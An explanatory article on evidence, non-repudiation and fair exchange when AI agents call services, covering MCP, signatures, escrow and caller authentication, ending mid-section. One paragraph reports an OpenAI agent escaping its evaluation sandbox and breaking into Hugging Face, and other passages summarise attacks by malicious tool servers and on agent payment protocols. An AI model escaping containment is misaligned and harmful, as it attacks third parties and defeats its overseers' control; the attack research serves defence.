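# Accountability and non-repudiation when AI agents call services or are called as services

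## What each side of a call can and cannot prove

An AI agent is a program in which a language model decides what to do next and ordinary software carries it out, by sending a message, running code or calling a service over a network. The service may be a weather database, a bank's payment system or another agent. When a call goes wrong, the parties may disagree about who asked for what or what the service did in response. *Accountability* means that an investigator can use evidence to trace a breach to a party that committed it, and that an innocent party can clear itself. *Non-repudiation* is the narrower property that a party cannot credibly deny an act to a third party, because evidence of the act exists. Both ideas are decades older than AI agents, but agents make them harder to apply, because a person who orders something from a web shop remembers doing so, whereas an agent may place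 the order while nobody is watching.

Many of these calls now use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that lets agents find and call external tools. Anthropic released it in November 2024, and since December 2025 it has belonged to a foundation under the Linux Foundation. *Two Years of MCP Builders* (Soria Parra and Delimarsky, 2026) reports more than 700 million downloads of the protocol's software kits in the thirty days to 23 November 2026, up from about 90 million a year earlier. In MCP, the *host* is the application that holds the conversation with the user, a *server* offers tools, and a *client* is the component inside the host that communicates with one server.

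### One call from start to end

Suppose an employee tells their company's purchasing agent to have a supply contract translated into English for at most 200 euros. The agent finds a translation service, orders the work for 200 euros, receives a text and tells the employee that the translation is ready. The translation service is also an agent, with its own language model, and it may call other services.

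The company is the *principal*, the person or organisation on whose behalf the agent acts. The *operator* is the party that runs the agent's software and controls its instructions, keys and logs. The company runs the agent itself, so it fills both roles. If it rented the agent from a software firm, that firm would be the operator, and the two could have disputes with each other as well as with the translation service. The purchasing agent is the *caller* and the translation agent is the *service*. A separate vendor hosts the purchasing agent's language model.

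The client first requests a list of tools from the server. Each entry has a name, a description and a schema, which formally specifies the inputs the tool accepts. The host gives this list to the model with the employee's instruction. The model then names a tool and fills in its inputs, which here are the contract, English as the target language and 200 euros as the price. *Tools* (2026), the part of the Model Context Protocol specification that covers this step, calls tools "model-controlled". It recommends, but does not require, that a human always be able to refuse a call, so the employee may never see the order.

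The operator's software, not the model, sends the request, which contains the tool's name, the inputs from the model's answer, a reference number and some metadata. The client usually gives its own name too, such as "my-app" in the sample request in Model Context Protocol's (2026) announcement of the current version. According to Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2026), the sender reports this name itself, the protocol does not verify it, and developers should not rely on it for security decisions. The reference number is little better as evidence, because it must differ only from the numbers of the sender's other unanswered requests, so a client can reuse it later. In the current version, the server must not infer anything from earlier requests, so it can link a price quote to the order that follows only if the client repeats an identifier for them.

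The service then does the work, or fails to. Its reply contains the translated text and a flag that marks errors. The host adds the reply to the model's input, and the model writes a report about the call for the employee. The report is new text, so it can be wrong even if every message between client and server was right.

### What each party sees

| Party | Sees | Does not see |
|---|---|---|
| Principal (through the employee) | The instruction and the agent's report | The request and the reply, except through the operator's records |
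| Operator | The instruction, the model's answers, the request and the reply | The work behind the reply |
| Model vendor | The text that enters and leaves the model, with the time and the account | What the operator's software actually sent and received |
| Translation service | The request, its own work and the reply that it sent | The employee's instruction, and whether the reply arrived |

The Model Context Protocol is designed to give a server only the context it needs and to keep the full conversation with the host. This protects the company's privacy but prevents the service from comparing the order with what the employee asked for.

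The vendor is outside the dispute and keeps records, so it could serve as a witness, but only to the model's inputs and outputs. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) assumes a vendor that logs the input, output, time, session and account of each model call for a limited period. Such a vendor does not see the agent's tools or its actions in the world, and the operator's software can alter a text before the model reads it. In the translation case, the vendor's log could show that the model asked for an English translation at 200 euros, but not whether the operator's software then sent that request, changed it or dropped it.

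The evidence needed to attribute an attack can be split between two organisations. In 2026, an OpenAI agent escaped from the sandbox in which OpenAI was evaluating it and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Hugging Face detected and contained the attack and began to reconstruct it, while OpenAI separately noticed odd activity in its evaluation. Each organisation had good records of its own side, but Hugging Face had no standard way to identify OpenAI from the traffic. Chocron and colleagues report that the attack was traced to OpenAI only when the two investigations connected.

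The operator sees more than anyone else on the caller's side, but it sees only the tool's reply, not what the tool did to produce it. *MCPShield* (Zhou, Zhang et al., 2026) represents a tool call as a record of four parts, ⟨*d*, *x*, *y*, *τ*⟩, where *d* is the tool's description, *x* the inputs, *y* the returned value and *τ* the execution trajectory, meaning what the tool did, such as the files it changed and the other services it called. By default, the client receives *y*, while *τ* stays where the tool ran. The server supplies both *d* and *y*, so *x* is the only part of the record that the caller produces.

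A dishonest server can therefore return a plausible *y* while *τ* contains something different. Zhou and colleagues tested agents built on six language models against 76 malicious servers, which used this trick and others, such as misleading descriptions. Without added protection, the agents withstood about 10 percent of the attacks on average. Some of the models were small or older, so the figure is a poor guide to how today's best agents would do. A better model would not give the caller a view of *τ*, though, because that depends on where the tool runs. Zhou and colleagues focused on servers that users host themselves, where they can install a monitor, but the translation service runs on somebody else's machine.

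### Four disputes

Some weeks later the company refuses to pay the 200 euros, or asks for them back. It could give any of these reasons:

1. "We never ordered it." The company denies that the request came from its agent. It may be sincere, since the model chose the tool and perhaps no employee saw the order. To answer, the service needs *evidence of origin*: proof, in the service's hands, that the company sent the message.
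2. "We ordered something else." The company admits to an order but says that it asked for a different document, another language or a lower price. Now the evidence of origin has to cover the exact content of the request. A record that the company's agent connected at 14:02 is no use.
3. "You never delivered." The service says that it sent the translation and the company says that nothing came. The service needs *evidence of receipt*, proof that the company got the reply. Its own record of having sent it is not enough, because replies do get lost, and from where the service stands a lost reply looks just like one that the company received and now denies.
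4. "You did not do the work you charged for." The company has a text. It says that the price included a second, careful revision and that the service delivered a first draft. Both sides may agree on every word that passed between them, and the quarrel is entirely about *τ*.

The service may be the one lying. It could invent an order, raise the price after the fact, or bill for a text it never sent, and the company would then need evidence to clear itself. This is difficult with an invented order, because the company would have to prove that it never placed the order.

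### Hashes, shared-key codes and signatures

Most technical answers to these disputes combine a few cryptographic tools. The simplest is the *hash*. A hash function *H* turns a message *m* of any length into a short string *H*(*m*), usually written as 64 characters for the common function SHA-256. The same message always gives the same hash, changing a single comma gives a completely different one, and nobody knows a practical way to find two messages with the same hash. If both sides agree on the hash of a contract, neither can later substitute another version. But anyone can compute a hash, since it involves no secret, so it ties a record to a document and not to a person.

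A *message authentication code* (MAC) uses a secret key *k* shared by sender and recipient. The sender computes a tag *t* = MAC(*k*, *m*) and sends it with the message *m*. The recipient recomputes the tag with its own copy of *k*. If the two tags match, the message came from someone with the key, and it did not change on the way.

Suppose the company and the translation service share such a key, and an order for 200 euros arrives with a valid tag. The service knows that only the two of them have *k* and that it did not make the tag itself, so it can conclude that the company did and start work. A judge cannot draw the same conclusion, because the judge has only the service's word that it did not make the tag. A valid tag proves only that someone with *k* made it, and the service has *k*. The service could have written an order *m*′ for 2,000 euros and computed *t*′ = MAC(*k*, *m*′), which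 would pass the same test. Because a forged order looks exactly like a real one, the company can deny a real order by calling it forged. The company could also forge a reply from the service.

Cavage, in a draft standard for signing web requests, concluded that shared secrets rule out non-repudiation and that TLS, the encryption behind secure web connections, does not provide it. TLS protects the data in a connection with keys that both ends hold, so either end could fabricate the transcript afterwards. A bearer token, a string that many services accept as a login from whoever presents it, does not help either, because a service that has received one could attach it to any request.

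A *digital signature* removes the need for a shared key. Under the *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)* (2023), published by NIST, the US government's technical standards agency, each signer has a secret private key *sk* and a matching public key *pk* that anyone may know. The signer hashes the message *m* and computes a signature *σ* = Sign(*sk*, *H*(*m*)). Anyone can run the check Verify(*pk*, *H*(*m*), *σ*), but only someone with the private key can make a signature that passes. The service can give the judge the order, the signature and the company's public key. The judge repeats the check and has no reason to suspect the service of forgery, because the service only ever had the public key.

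What a signature proves also depends on facts outside the mathematics. The private key must have stayed secret, as NIST stresses, because a thief's signature is indistinguishable from the owner's. The judge must have grounds to believe that the public key belongs to the company. A signature can also be reused. If the service presents the same signed order ten times and asks for 2,000 euros, the check succeeds every time. The signed text therefore needs a unique order number, and MCP's reference number doesn't meet this need because it can be reused. When an agent places the order, the key is usually in the operator's software, so a valid signature shows that someone with access to the key signed the order but doesn't show that the employee wanted it.

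A record labelled a "signature" may contain a MAC rather than a digital signature. *JSON Web Signature (JWS)* (Jones, Bradley and Sakimura, 2015) defines a format that can carry either, so a reader has to check the algorithm before treating such a record as evidence. MCP's core messages are unsigned. *MCPS* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a layer that would sign each message, and other developers sign a record of the whole call, known as a signed receipt.

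### What the tools establish, and for whom

*Authentication* establishes who is calling. The service checks this for its own benefit at the time of the call, and a MAC is sufficient. *Authorisation* establishes whether the caller may do what it asks. The purchasing agent can prove that it is the company's agent and still have no permission to spend 200 euros. According to the Model Context Protocol (MCP) roadmap of August 2026, MCP's procedure for granting permission relies on a person to approve access in a browser, and that person is often absent when an agent makes the call. *Integrity* means that a message has not changed since its sender produced it, even if that sender is an impostor.

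Unlike all of these, non-repudiation requires evidence that convinces someone who was not there and trusts neither side. Authentication only has to convince the service. ITU, the UN agency for telecommunications, defines repudiation as a party's denial that it took part in all or part of a communication. A digital signature on the order can refute "we never ordered it" and, if it covers the inputs and the price, "we ordered something else". It does not help resolve the two complaints about delivery and work, because they concern what happened after the order.

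Accountability is the widest of the five terms. In the ITU's vocabulary, it is a requirement, and authentication, access control, integrity, audit and non-repudiation are among the functions that serve such requirements. A service that holds a signed order for every job is still not accountable for its work if no evidence would reveal a job it skipped.

### Why an ordinary log settles none of the disputes

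The operator's software and the service each log every request and reply. These logs are ordinary files or database tables, so whoever administers the machine can add, change or delete an entry without leaving a trace in the log itself.

If a company denies placing an order that appears in the service's log but not in its own, either the service added the entry or the company removed it, and a judge cannot tell from the two logs which happened. If the company says it ordered something else, the logs contain different versions of the same entry, and the judge again cannot tell which is true. If the company says the service never delivered, the service can produce an entry showing that it sent the reply, and the company can produce a log with no record of receiving it. Both logs could be accurate. If the company says the service did not do the work it charged for, the only log of that work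 is the service's own. A judge may still believe one side, but because of how credible the witnesses seem or how the firm keeps its records.

Engineers built these logs mostly for finding faults, and they work well for that. In *Right to History*, Zhang (2026) distinguishes knowing what an agent did from being able to prove it to third parties, and argues that existing agent software offers little such proof. Zhang's own system, PunkGo, stores each action in a tree of hashes so that an agent cannot rewrite its history undetected. But Zhang concedes that a person with full administrative access to the computer could stop the program, edit the stored data and rebuild the tree; on the company's own machines, that person works for the company.

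## How two parties who distrust each other exchange proof

Digital signatures could settle the first three disputes over the translation, but only if each side already holds the other's signature when the dispute starts. One side has to send its signature first, and the other can then refuse to send its own.

Suppose the company signs its order and the translation service signs its reply. When the order arrives, the service has evidence of origin, but the company cannot yet prove that anyone received the order. Once the signed translation arrives, the company has the text and proof of who sent it, while the service has no proof of delivery. An ordinary request and reply therefore leaves the caller with an advantage, because it can still claim that the service never delivered, even though both parties signed everything they sent.

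The obvious fix is to ask the company for a signed acknowledgement, as many firms do. AS2, a standard that the Internet Engineering Task Force published in 2005 for sending orders and invoices between businesses, lets a sender request a signed delivery notice. The recipient's software hashes the document and returns a short signed notice containing the hash. The sender checks the hash against its own copy and files the notice as evidence of receipt. But the recipient already has the document when it decides whether to sign, so it can refuse, just as a party can refuse to co-sign a record of a call. A refusal also looks the same as a lost notice. A retailer and a supplier who trade every week can live with this because a partner who withholds notices will soon lose the business, but that threat is weaker against a translation service that an agent may use only once.

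*Some Remarks on a Fair Exchange Protocol* (Zhou, Deng and Bao, 2000) sets out two properties that a better procedure would need. An exchange has *fairness* if it ends either with each party holding the item it expected or with neither having learned anything useful about the other's item. It has *timeliness* if each party can end the exchange alone at any moment without losing fairness. Asokan's thesis *Fairness in Electronic Commerce* (1998) distinguishes strong fairness, which the procedure guarantees while it runs, from weak fairness, where a cheated party at least has enough evidence to put things right in a later dispute. An AS2 sender has neither strong nor weak fairness if its partner doesn't respond.

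### The Zhou-Gollmann protocol

Zhou and Gollmann (1996), in *A fair non-repudiation protocol*, use a trusted third party but try to minimize its work. The sender encrypts the message *M* with a new key *K* to produce the ciphertext *C*. Neither *C* nor *K* is useful without the other. The sender gives *C* directly to the recipient but releases *K* only through the third party, after the recipient has signed for *C*.

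To deliver the translation this way, the service acts as sender (A) and the company as recipient (B). *M* is the translated contract, and *L* is a random label that links the messages of this delivery. Sign_A(...) means A's signature over the listed items. Each signed text also includes a flag for its purpose, so nobody can pass off evidence of origin as a receipt.

1. The service sends the company *L*, *C* and the evidence of origin, NRO = Sign_A(flag, B, *L*, *C*). The company now has a text it cannot read and proof that the service sent it.
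2. The company returns the evidence of receipt, NRR = Sign_B(flag, A, *L*, *C*). It is signing for a sealed envelope.
3. The service lodges the key with the third party by sending *L*, *K* and Sign_A(flag, B, *L*, *K*).
4. The third party checks this signature and places a key confirmation, con_K = Sign_TTP(flag, A, B, *L*, *K*), in a public directory. The company fetches it, takes *K* from it and decrypts the translation.
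5. The service fetches the same confirmation. It may do so before or after the company.

If the company stops after message 1, it has only ciphertext. If the service stops after message 2, it has a receipt for ciphertext, which does not prove that the company could read the text. To complete its proof, the service needs con_K, which it can get only by lodging the key, and this makes the key available to the company too.

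The receipt has to include *C*. The service chooses the label *L*, so a receipt for *L* alone would let it deliver a rough draft, later encrypt a polished version with the same *K*, and tell a judge that the company had signed for the polished version. Bella and Paulson's *Mechanical Proofs about a Non-Repudiation Protocol* omits *C* from the receipt in its overview of the messages but includes it in the formal model used in its proofs.

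If the case goes to a judge, each side hands over the following:

| | The service | The company |
|---|---|---|
| Wants to prove | The company received *M* | The service sent *M* |
| Signature of the other side | Evidence of receipt (NRR) | Evidence of origin (NRO) |
| Signature of the third party | con_K | con_K |
| Other items | *M*, *C*, *K*, *L* | *M*, *C*, *K*, *L* |

The judge checks both signatures, confirms that they carry the same label, decrypts *C* with *K* and compares the result with *M*. The judge needs no record of the network traffic and does not have to believe either party.

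The company can send its order the same way, with the roles reversed. The service then gets evidence that the company ordered this document, in this language, at this price, and the company gets evidence that the service received the order. The delivered message should contain a hash of the order so that a judge can match the two. The whole process takes ten messages, compared with two for an ordinary call.

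### What the machine-checked proofs establish

Bella and Paulson checked the protocol with Isabelle, a program that verifies mathematical proofs. They model the protocol as the set of all possible histories of a network on which any number of parties run it. Parties may run several sessions at once and abandon any of them, and messages may get lost. They prove a property by showing that every step the protocol allows preserves it.

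For the recipient, they proved that anyone who holds con_K and the evidence of origin can be sure that the sender submitted *K* and sent *C* under the same label *L*. A judge can therefore conclude that the sender sent *M*. The sender's guarantee is slightly weaker. Its evidence shows that the recipient got *C* and that the third party made *K* available, so the recipient could read the message. It does not show that the recipient fetched the key, but a recipient that chose not to fetch it is still accountable for the message.

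By the fairness theorems, once either party holds con_K, the other already has that party's signature and can fetch con_K too. After message 1, the recipient briefly has an advantage because it holds a signature and the sender holds none. But Bella and Paulson point out that the recipient can't win a dispute with this signature without con_K, and by the time con_K exists, the sender has equivalent evidence.

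In the first version of the model, parties may quit but can send only the messages that the protocol prescribes. A second version adds a spy who reads all traffic, knows some parties' private keys, and can send any message that this knowledge allows. The guarantees still hold, with small changes, if the third party is honest and the spy does not have the private key of the party whom a signature is meant to identify. The second condition is hard to meet for an agent whose key is stored in software that also reads text from strangers. Bella and Paulson add that their model could be too abstract, and that their proofs make the protocol more credible but do not remove all doubt.

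The properties they proved did not include timeliness, and the five messages do not provide it. Once the company has signed the receipt, it has no message it can send to cancel. The service might lodge the key in a minute, next week or never, so the company must keep checking the directory. It loses no evidence by waiting, but its agent cannot safely order the translation elsewhere in the meantime.

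### Why the third party cannot be removed

Even and Yacobi proved in 1980 that two parties who distrust each other cannot exchange items fairly on their own. *Fair Exchange*, by Pagnia, Vogt and Gärtner, sketches the proof, which works by contradiction.

No protocol in which the company and the service only send messages back and forth, with no third party, can be fair. Any such protocol must end, so there is some round *n* in which the company first has enough information to obtain the translation. The service distrusts the company, so it will take part in round *n* only if it already has a valid receipt from some earlier round *n*′. At the end of round *n*′, the service therefore has the receipt and the company does not have the translation. The protocol is unfair because the service could stop there.

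Pagnia and Gärtner reached the same conclusion in 1999 by relating fair exchange to consensus, the problem of getting computers to agree when some of them may fail. Garbinato and Rickebusch (2010) proved that fair exchange remains impossible even on a network with known time limits, unless there is an identified participant whom all the others can trust in advance. The impossibility therefore does not arise only because a waiting party cannot tell a delayed message from a withheld one.

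The result leaves room for approximations. The parties can reveal their items a little at a time, so that neither is ever far ahead, or use a randomised protocol in which a cheat does not know which message will be decisive. According to *Multi-Party Non-Repudiation*, by Onieva, Zhou and Lopez, the gradual method requires both sides to have equal computing power, and the fairness of the randomised method depends on the number of rounds. An agent on a laptop has less computing power than a service in a data centre. Zhou, Deng and Bao considered gradual exchange impractical because of the number of messages.

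Designers have therefore focused on reducing the third party's workload. Onieva and colleagues distinguish three kinds of third party. An *in-line* one relays every message, an *on-line* one takes part in every exchange but doesn't relay every message, and an *off-line* one acts only when something goes wrong. Zhou and Gollmann's third party is on-line. It handles only a short key, but it does so for every delivery, and recipients can't read what they are sent while it is down.

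### Calling the third party only when something goes wrong

Asokan, Schunter and Waidner introduced *optimistic* exchange in 1997, with an off-line third party. In a later protocol by Asokan, Shoup and Waidner, either party can also force a fair and timely end without the other's cooperation. Zhou, Deng and Bao examined a version of it for certified mail. For the translation, it would run as follows:

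1. The service sends the translation encrypted with the third party's public key, together with a hash of the translation, and signs both.
2. The company signs what it received, together with the hash of a secret random number.
3. The service sends the translation in readable form.
4. The company reveals the random number, which completes its receipt.

If every message arrives, the third party is not involved. If message 3 fails to arrive, the company can take the first two messages and its random number to the third party, which decrypts the translation for the company. If message 4 fails to arrive, the service can go to the third party and get a signed affidavit that counts as a receipt. If message 2 fails to arrive, the service can cancel, and the third party will then refuse to complete the exchange.

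Zhou, Deng and Bao found a flaw in the cancellation step. A dishonest company can send message 2 only to the third party, which decrypts the translation. When the service hears nothing and asks to cancel, the third party replies that the company has already completed the exchange and that the service should apply for its affidavit. But the application must contain message 2, which the service never received. The company ends up with the translation, and the service has neither a receipt nor a cancellation.

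To fix this, the third party gives the service the company's message 2 and random number when the service asks to cancel too late. Zhou, Deng and Bao also designed a variant that keeps the ciphertext and key separate, as in 1996. In a dispute, their third party handles only the key and never sees the translation, which matters if the contract is confidential.

In *On the security of fair non-repudiation protocols*, Gürgens, Rudolph and Vogt (2005) analysed two non-repudiation protocols and found new attacks on their fairness and termination. They traced the attacks to design weaknesses that other protocols share. A developer who adds signed acknowledgements to an agent protocol without a formal analysis will probably introduce some of the same weaknesses.

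One drawback of the optimistic approach cannot be fixed. Chadha, Mitchell and colleagues proved in *Contract Signing, Optimism, and Advantage* that in any fair, optimistic and timely protocol, a party that delays calling the third party gives its opponent an advantage. In the repaired mail protocol, for example, the company signs in message 2, and while it waits, the service can either complete the delivery or cancel it. If another customer offers more for the same slot, the service can drop the company without breaking any rule. The company could call the third party at once, but if everyone did so, the third party would again be involved in every exchange.

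### A fair exchange of a bad translation

All of these protocols treat *M* as a string of characters and do not check its content. If the service encrypted a first draft, a translation of the wrong contract or ten pages of nonsense, the company would still sign for the ciphertext, the third party would confirm the key, and the exchange would count as fair.

The company can prove exactly which text the service sent, so the service cannot present a better one in court, and an expert can compare the text with the order. If the company ordered French and got German, that comparison may be enough. But the signatures cannot show whether the service carried out the second revision.

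Pagnia and colleagues include quality in their definition of fair exchange, at least in principle. Each party describes the item it wants, and a verification function checks whether an item matches its description. The third party can run this function before it releases anything. This works well for items with a formal test, such as a digital signature or a software package whose correct hash is public, but not for a promise such as "high performance", which has no such test.

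Pagnia and colleagues also show how a seller can defeat a simple test. A buyer wants a text on some subject and asks the third party to check that it contains certain keywords. The seller sees the test and pieces together an arbitrary text from those words that passes. Checking that the translation is in English, has the right length and uses the company's legal terms has the same weakness. A language model could do the checking, but then both sides would have to accept its judgement as they would a human arbitrator's.

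### Escrow for agents

A payment can be part of the exchange too. According to Pagnia and colleagues, if a third party can revoke an item, its owner should send it first, because the owner can recover it if the other side fails to deliver. A buyer whose payment can be revoked should therefore pay before receiving a translation, which can't be revoked once read. In *escrow*, a third party holds the buyer's money until there are grounds to pay the seller or refund the buyer.

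Several recent designs add escrow to x402, a standard launched in May 2025 that lets agents pay for web services in cryptocurrency. In x402, the agent signs a payment, the service does the work, an intermediary settles the payment on a blockchain, and only then does the service hand over the result. *A402* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) argues that this exposes both sides, because the service works before its payment is final and the agent pays before it has the result. *Five Attacks on x402 Agentic Payment Protocol* (Li, Wang and Wang, 2026) describes five attacks that exploit gaps in the procedure. All five worked when tried on test networks and live services, and they led either to service without payment or to payment without service.

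A blockchain is a ledger maintained by many computers. It can run a *smart contract*, a program that holds money and pays it out by fixed rules. Della Monica, Visconti and colleagues (2025), in *Public Channel-Based Fair Exchange Protocols with Advertising*, explain how a smart contract can replace the trusted third party. The seller encrypts the item and gives the buyer the ciphertext and a value that commits the seller to one key. The buyer locks the price in a smart contract that pays whoever publishes the matching key. When the seller publishes the key to collect the money, the buyer can read it too. Zhou and Gollmann's directory worked on the same principle, but the reward was a complete proof instead of money. Both parties now have to trust the program and the blockchain. The buyer also needs some assurance that the ciphertext contains the right item, but this can be proved mathematically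 only for properties the parties can state formally.

*A402* combines this principle with secure hardware, a part of a processor that the machine's owner can neither read nor alter. The service runs the request inside this hardware, which generates a secret number *t*, encrypts the result with *t*, and produces an incomplete signature on the payment. Anyone who knows *t* can complete the signature, and anyone who sees both the incomplete and the completed signature can calculate *t*. The agent's side receives the encrypted result and the incomplete signature, checks the signature, and approves the payment. Normally the service then reveals *t* directly. If the agent's side stops responding, the service can complete the signature and claim the money on the blockchain, but this lets the agent's side calculate *t* and decrypt the result.

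The *A402* prototype handled up to 2,875 requests a second with a delay of about 350 milliseconds, so fairness need not make calls slow. The guarantee depends on the hardware, its manufacturer and the blockchain, and the design does not cover attacks that extract secrets from the hardware indirectly, such as through timing. "Correctly executed" means only that the registered program ran, so the service still gets its 200 euros if that program translates poorly.

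For purchases that take days, *Agentic Settlement Protocol* (Mohammadkhani, Khekade and Kakkad, 2026) describes an escrow that covers goods, appointments and freelance work. The buyer's agent signs an authorisation that includes a hash of the whole offer, so neither side can change the price or the deadlines afterwards. A smart contract holds the money, and a manager releases it when the seller's order system reports delivery. In the reference version, the manager is the designers' own firm, XDC AI. If the money has not been released when the hold expires, the buyer can take it back without the manager's help.

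The design assumes that the seller's system reports honestly and that the manager does not invent evidence. Mohammadkhani and colleagues acknowledge that their delivery receipt records only what the manager says the seller's system reported, so it does not prove that the seller delivered. In the translation dispute, the judge would still have to rely on the service's own log, although a manager would have signed it. Refunds and a period for objections limit the damage. Mohammadkhani and colleagues have not yet measured how the system performs.

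Other designs use a third agent as the judge. On the Agent Commerce Protocol, a marketplace where agents hire one another, an evaluator agent judges the work before the escrow pays. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) found that every job there settles through one shared smart contract, which deducts fees for the platform and the evaluator. An evaluator could read the translation, which none of the cryptographic protocols do. But *SoK* (2026), a survey of security in agent commerce, lists four ways to corrupt the verdict. The seller can bribe the evaluator, one party can secretly run both the seller and the evaluator, an attacker can register many evaluators to improve the odds that one is selected, or an attacker can substitute its own evaluator just before the assignment takes effect.

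When the price depends on use, the parties can dispute the amount. *TrustedARI* (2026) has the buyer lock a deposit and settles the bill using a cryptographic proof that the billing figures came unaltered from the service's reply. This stops the buyer from understating the bill, but the service can still overstate usage in its reply.

*Bonded Recourse for Smart-Contract Settlement of Compensable Agent Side Effects* (2026) covers harm that an agent causes. The agent's operator deposits a bond, and a claim that others can check against signed receipts succeeds unless somebody challenges it within a set time. Challenged claims can go to an arbitrator, as can some claims with missing evidence. Paying unchallenged claims is safe only if somebody has reason to watch for false ones. The paper concedes that having a trusted platform hold the money and pay it out would be simpler. For a 200-euro translation,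 a platform is probably the better choice if the company and the service can agree on one.

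## How a service establishes who is calling

Protocols for exchanging proof assume that each side already has the other's public key. The translation service usually has much less information about its caller. It must accept or refuse each request within a fraction of a second, even if it has never dealt with the agent before. Most methods for identifying callers are designed to help with that decision, not to persuade a judge, and they differ greatly in the evidence they leave.

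### API keys and bearer tokens

An *API key* is a long random string that a service issues when a customer registers. The purchasing agent's software sends the key with every request, and the service looks it up to find the company's account.

An *access token* does a similar job under OAuth, the standard that lets a user give an application limited access to an account without revealing a password. A separate *authorization server* issues the token, which often lists the account, the permissions, the intended service and an expiry time, and carries the server's signature. The translation service checks the signature and each field.

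API keys and ordinary access tokens are *bearer* credentials, which work for anyone who has a copy, so the service's own log entry is the only evidence that an agent placed an order. The signature on an access token proves that the authorization server gave the agent permission to order, but not that the agent did so.

### Tokens bound to a key

A stolen token is useless to a thief if the caller must also prove that it holds a private key. DPoP (Demonstrating Proof of Possession), which the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) standardised in 2023, works as follows:

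1. The agent's software creates a key pair and proves to the authorization server that it holds the private key. The server puts a hash of the public key in the access token.
2. For each request, the software signs a short proof containing the HTTP method (such as GET or POST), the web address, the time, a unique number and a hash of the token.
3. The service checks the signature and confirms that the key matches the token, that the method and address match the request, that the time is recent and that the number is new.

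If the service keeps the proof and the token, it can show a judge that someone with the agent's key contacted this address at this time, which is good evidence against a claim that no contact took place. But the proof does not cover the body of the request, which contains the document, the language and the price, so a proof made for a 20-euro order would fit a 200-euro order equally well. This limitation matters more with MCP, because a client sends all its calls to one address with the same HTTP method.

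*Mutual TLS* checks the caller's identity while setting up the encrypted connection. The client presents a certificate, which normally only the server does, and signs the connection's opening messages to prove that it has the matching private key. An access token can include a hash of the client's certificate, so that the token works only over that client's connections.

Mutual TLS authenticates the caller as firmly as DPoP but leaves weaker evidence. The client signs only the opening of the connection, so the order itself is protected only by keys that both sides share, as in ordinary TLS. In many data centres, a separate machine handles the encryption and reports to the service which certificate the client presented. That report is then the service's only evidence of who called, and the same firm may own both machines.

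### Signed requests

A signature can cover the request itself. HTTP Message Signatures, which the IETF published in 2024 as RFC 9421, succeeds Cavage's draft. The agent's software chooses which parts of the request to cover, such as the method, host name and path, and writes them in a fixed format, one per line. It adds the time and an identifier for its key, signs the resulting text, and sends the signature with the list of covered parts. The service rebuilds the text from the request it received and checks the signature.

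To make the signature cover the request body, the software puts a hash of the body in a header and includes that header in the signed parts. The service must then hash the body itself and check that the two hashes match. Otherwise, someone could alter the order and the signature would still be valid. The standard also permits MACs in place of digital signatures, but a MAC would not convince a judge as a digital signature would.

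A judge can repeat the check months later if the service has kept the body, the covered headers, the signature and the public key. The service also needs evidence that the key belonged to the company on the day of the order. Companies replace their keys, so a service that looks up a key online should keep a dated copy of what it found.

*Web Bot Auth*, which an IETF working group is developing, applies RFC 9421 to automated visitors. The operator publishes its public keys in a directory on its own website. Each request names that site, and the service fetches the key and checks the signature. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent signs its requests this way. The minimum signature covers little more than the host name and a short period of validity, which is enough for a service to admit a known agent. However, a dishonest service could attach the same signature to a different order within that period. An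 operator that wants evidence of the order must also sign the method, path and body.

| Method | What the caller signs | What the service can show a judge |
|---|---|---|
| API key or bearer token | Nothing | Its own log |
| Mutual TLS | The opening of the connection | At most, that the key's holder connected |
| DPoP | Method, address, time and token | The key's holder contacted this address |
| Web Bot Auth, minimum | Host name and period of validity | The key's holder meant to visit this site |
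| RFC 9421 with a body hash | The parts listed, including the order | The key's holder sent this order |

Even the strongest of these identifies the holder of a key, and whether the order is what the user wanted is a separate matter.

Nguyen and Husain (2026), in *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)*, measured how such checks affect security. In their design, each agent signs its requests, and its organisation issues a certificate for its key. They simulated 14 attacks on agents built on five language models. Without any checks, the agents stopped an attacker with no credentials only 20 percent of the time, when the model happened to refuse. Requiring a signature raised this to 100 percent. When attackers used forged or stolen certificates, checking the certificates raised the rate from 56 to 100 percent. Turning on all of the design's checks, including those on the agent's software and permissions,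 raised the share of attacks contained from 43 to 84 percent and added about 174 microseconds per request.

These figures cover attacks during a call, not later disputes. The whole simulation ran in a single process, so no signature crossed a network. The prototype also stored each certificate's expiry date outside the signed data, though Nguyen and Husain say a full deployment would sign it. Without that signature, anyone who holds the certificate could change the date, so a judge could not rely on it.

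### Delegation chains

Suppose the purchasing agent delegates the order to a sub-agent that another firm runs. The request carries that firm's key, so the service must check whether the company authorized it. The *delegation chain* is the sequence of grants of authority that connects the company to the request.

Suppose also that the spending limit shrinks at each step. The company allows the purchasing agent 200 euros. The purchasing agent keeps 50 euros for corrections and allows the sub-agent 150. The sub-agent accepts a quote of 120 euros and needs to send the service a permission limited to that amount.

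OAuth handles this with *token exchange*, standardised in 2020. The purchasing agent gives the authorization server two tokens, one for the employee and one for itself, and receives a new token that identifies the employee as the subject and the purchasing agent as the *actor*, the party acting for the subject. When the sub-agent takes over, the server issues another token, with the sub-agent as the current actor and the purchasing agent nested inside as the previous one. An extension to OAuth allows the token to include an amount.

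The standard treats the earlier actors as information only, and services must not base access decisions on them. The token shows the translation service a limit of 150 euros, but not that the limit above it was 200. If the authorization server mistakenly issued a token for 1,500 euros, the service could not detect the error. IETF's *Cross-Org Agent Delegation* (2026), an individual's draft that the organisation has not endorsed, says that often only the issuer's policy prevents a later grant from exceeding an earlier one, so an outsider cannot check whether it does. If the company runs the authorization server, the server's signature still binds the company, but it does not show that either agent agreed to anything.

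*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) extends the OAuth model by using three tokens. One identifies the user, another identifies the agent, and the third links the two and specifies what the agent may do. Nguyen and Husain describe the result as limited authority that the user can revoke. A service that keeps all three tokens can show who delegated what to which agent, if it trusts whoever issued them.

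In Goswami's *Agentic JWT* (2025), each agent has its own key, and each token carries a hash of the agent's prompt, tools and configuration, along with a record of how the task passed from one agent to the next. If an attacker rewrites an agent's prompt, the hash no longer matches. Goswami's prototype blocked replayed requests, impersonation and requests that exceeded the agent's permissions, and it added less than a millisecond per call. But a software library on the operator's machine computes the hash, so an operator who controls that library could report the approved prompt and run a different one.

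### A token that can only get narrower

*Biscuit*, an open-source token format, lets a service check the shrinking limit for itself. A Biscuit token is a series of blocks. The first block grants authority, and each later one can only add restrictions. For the translation, the blocks would be:

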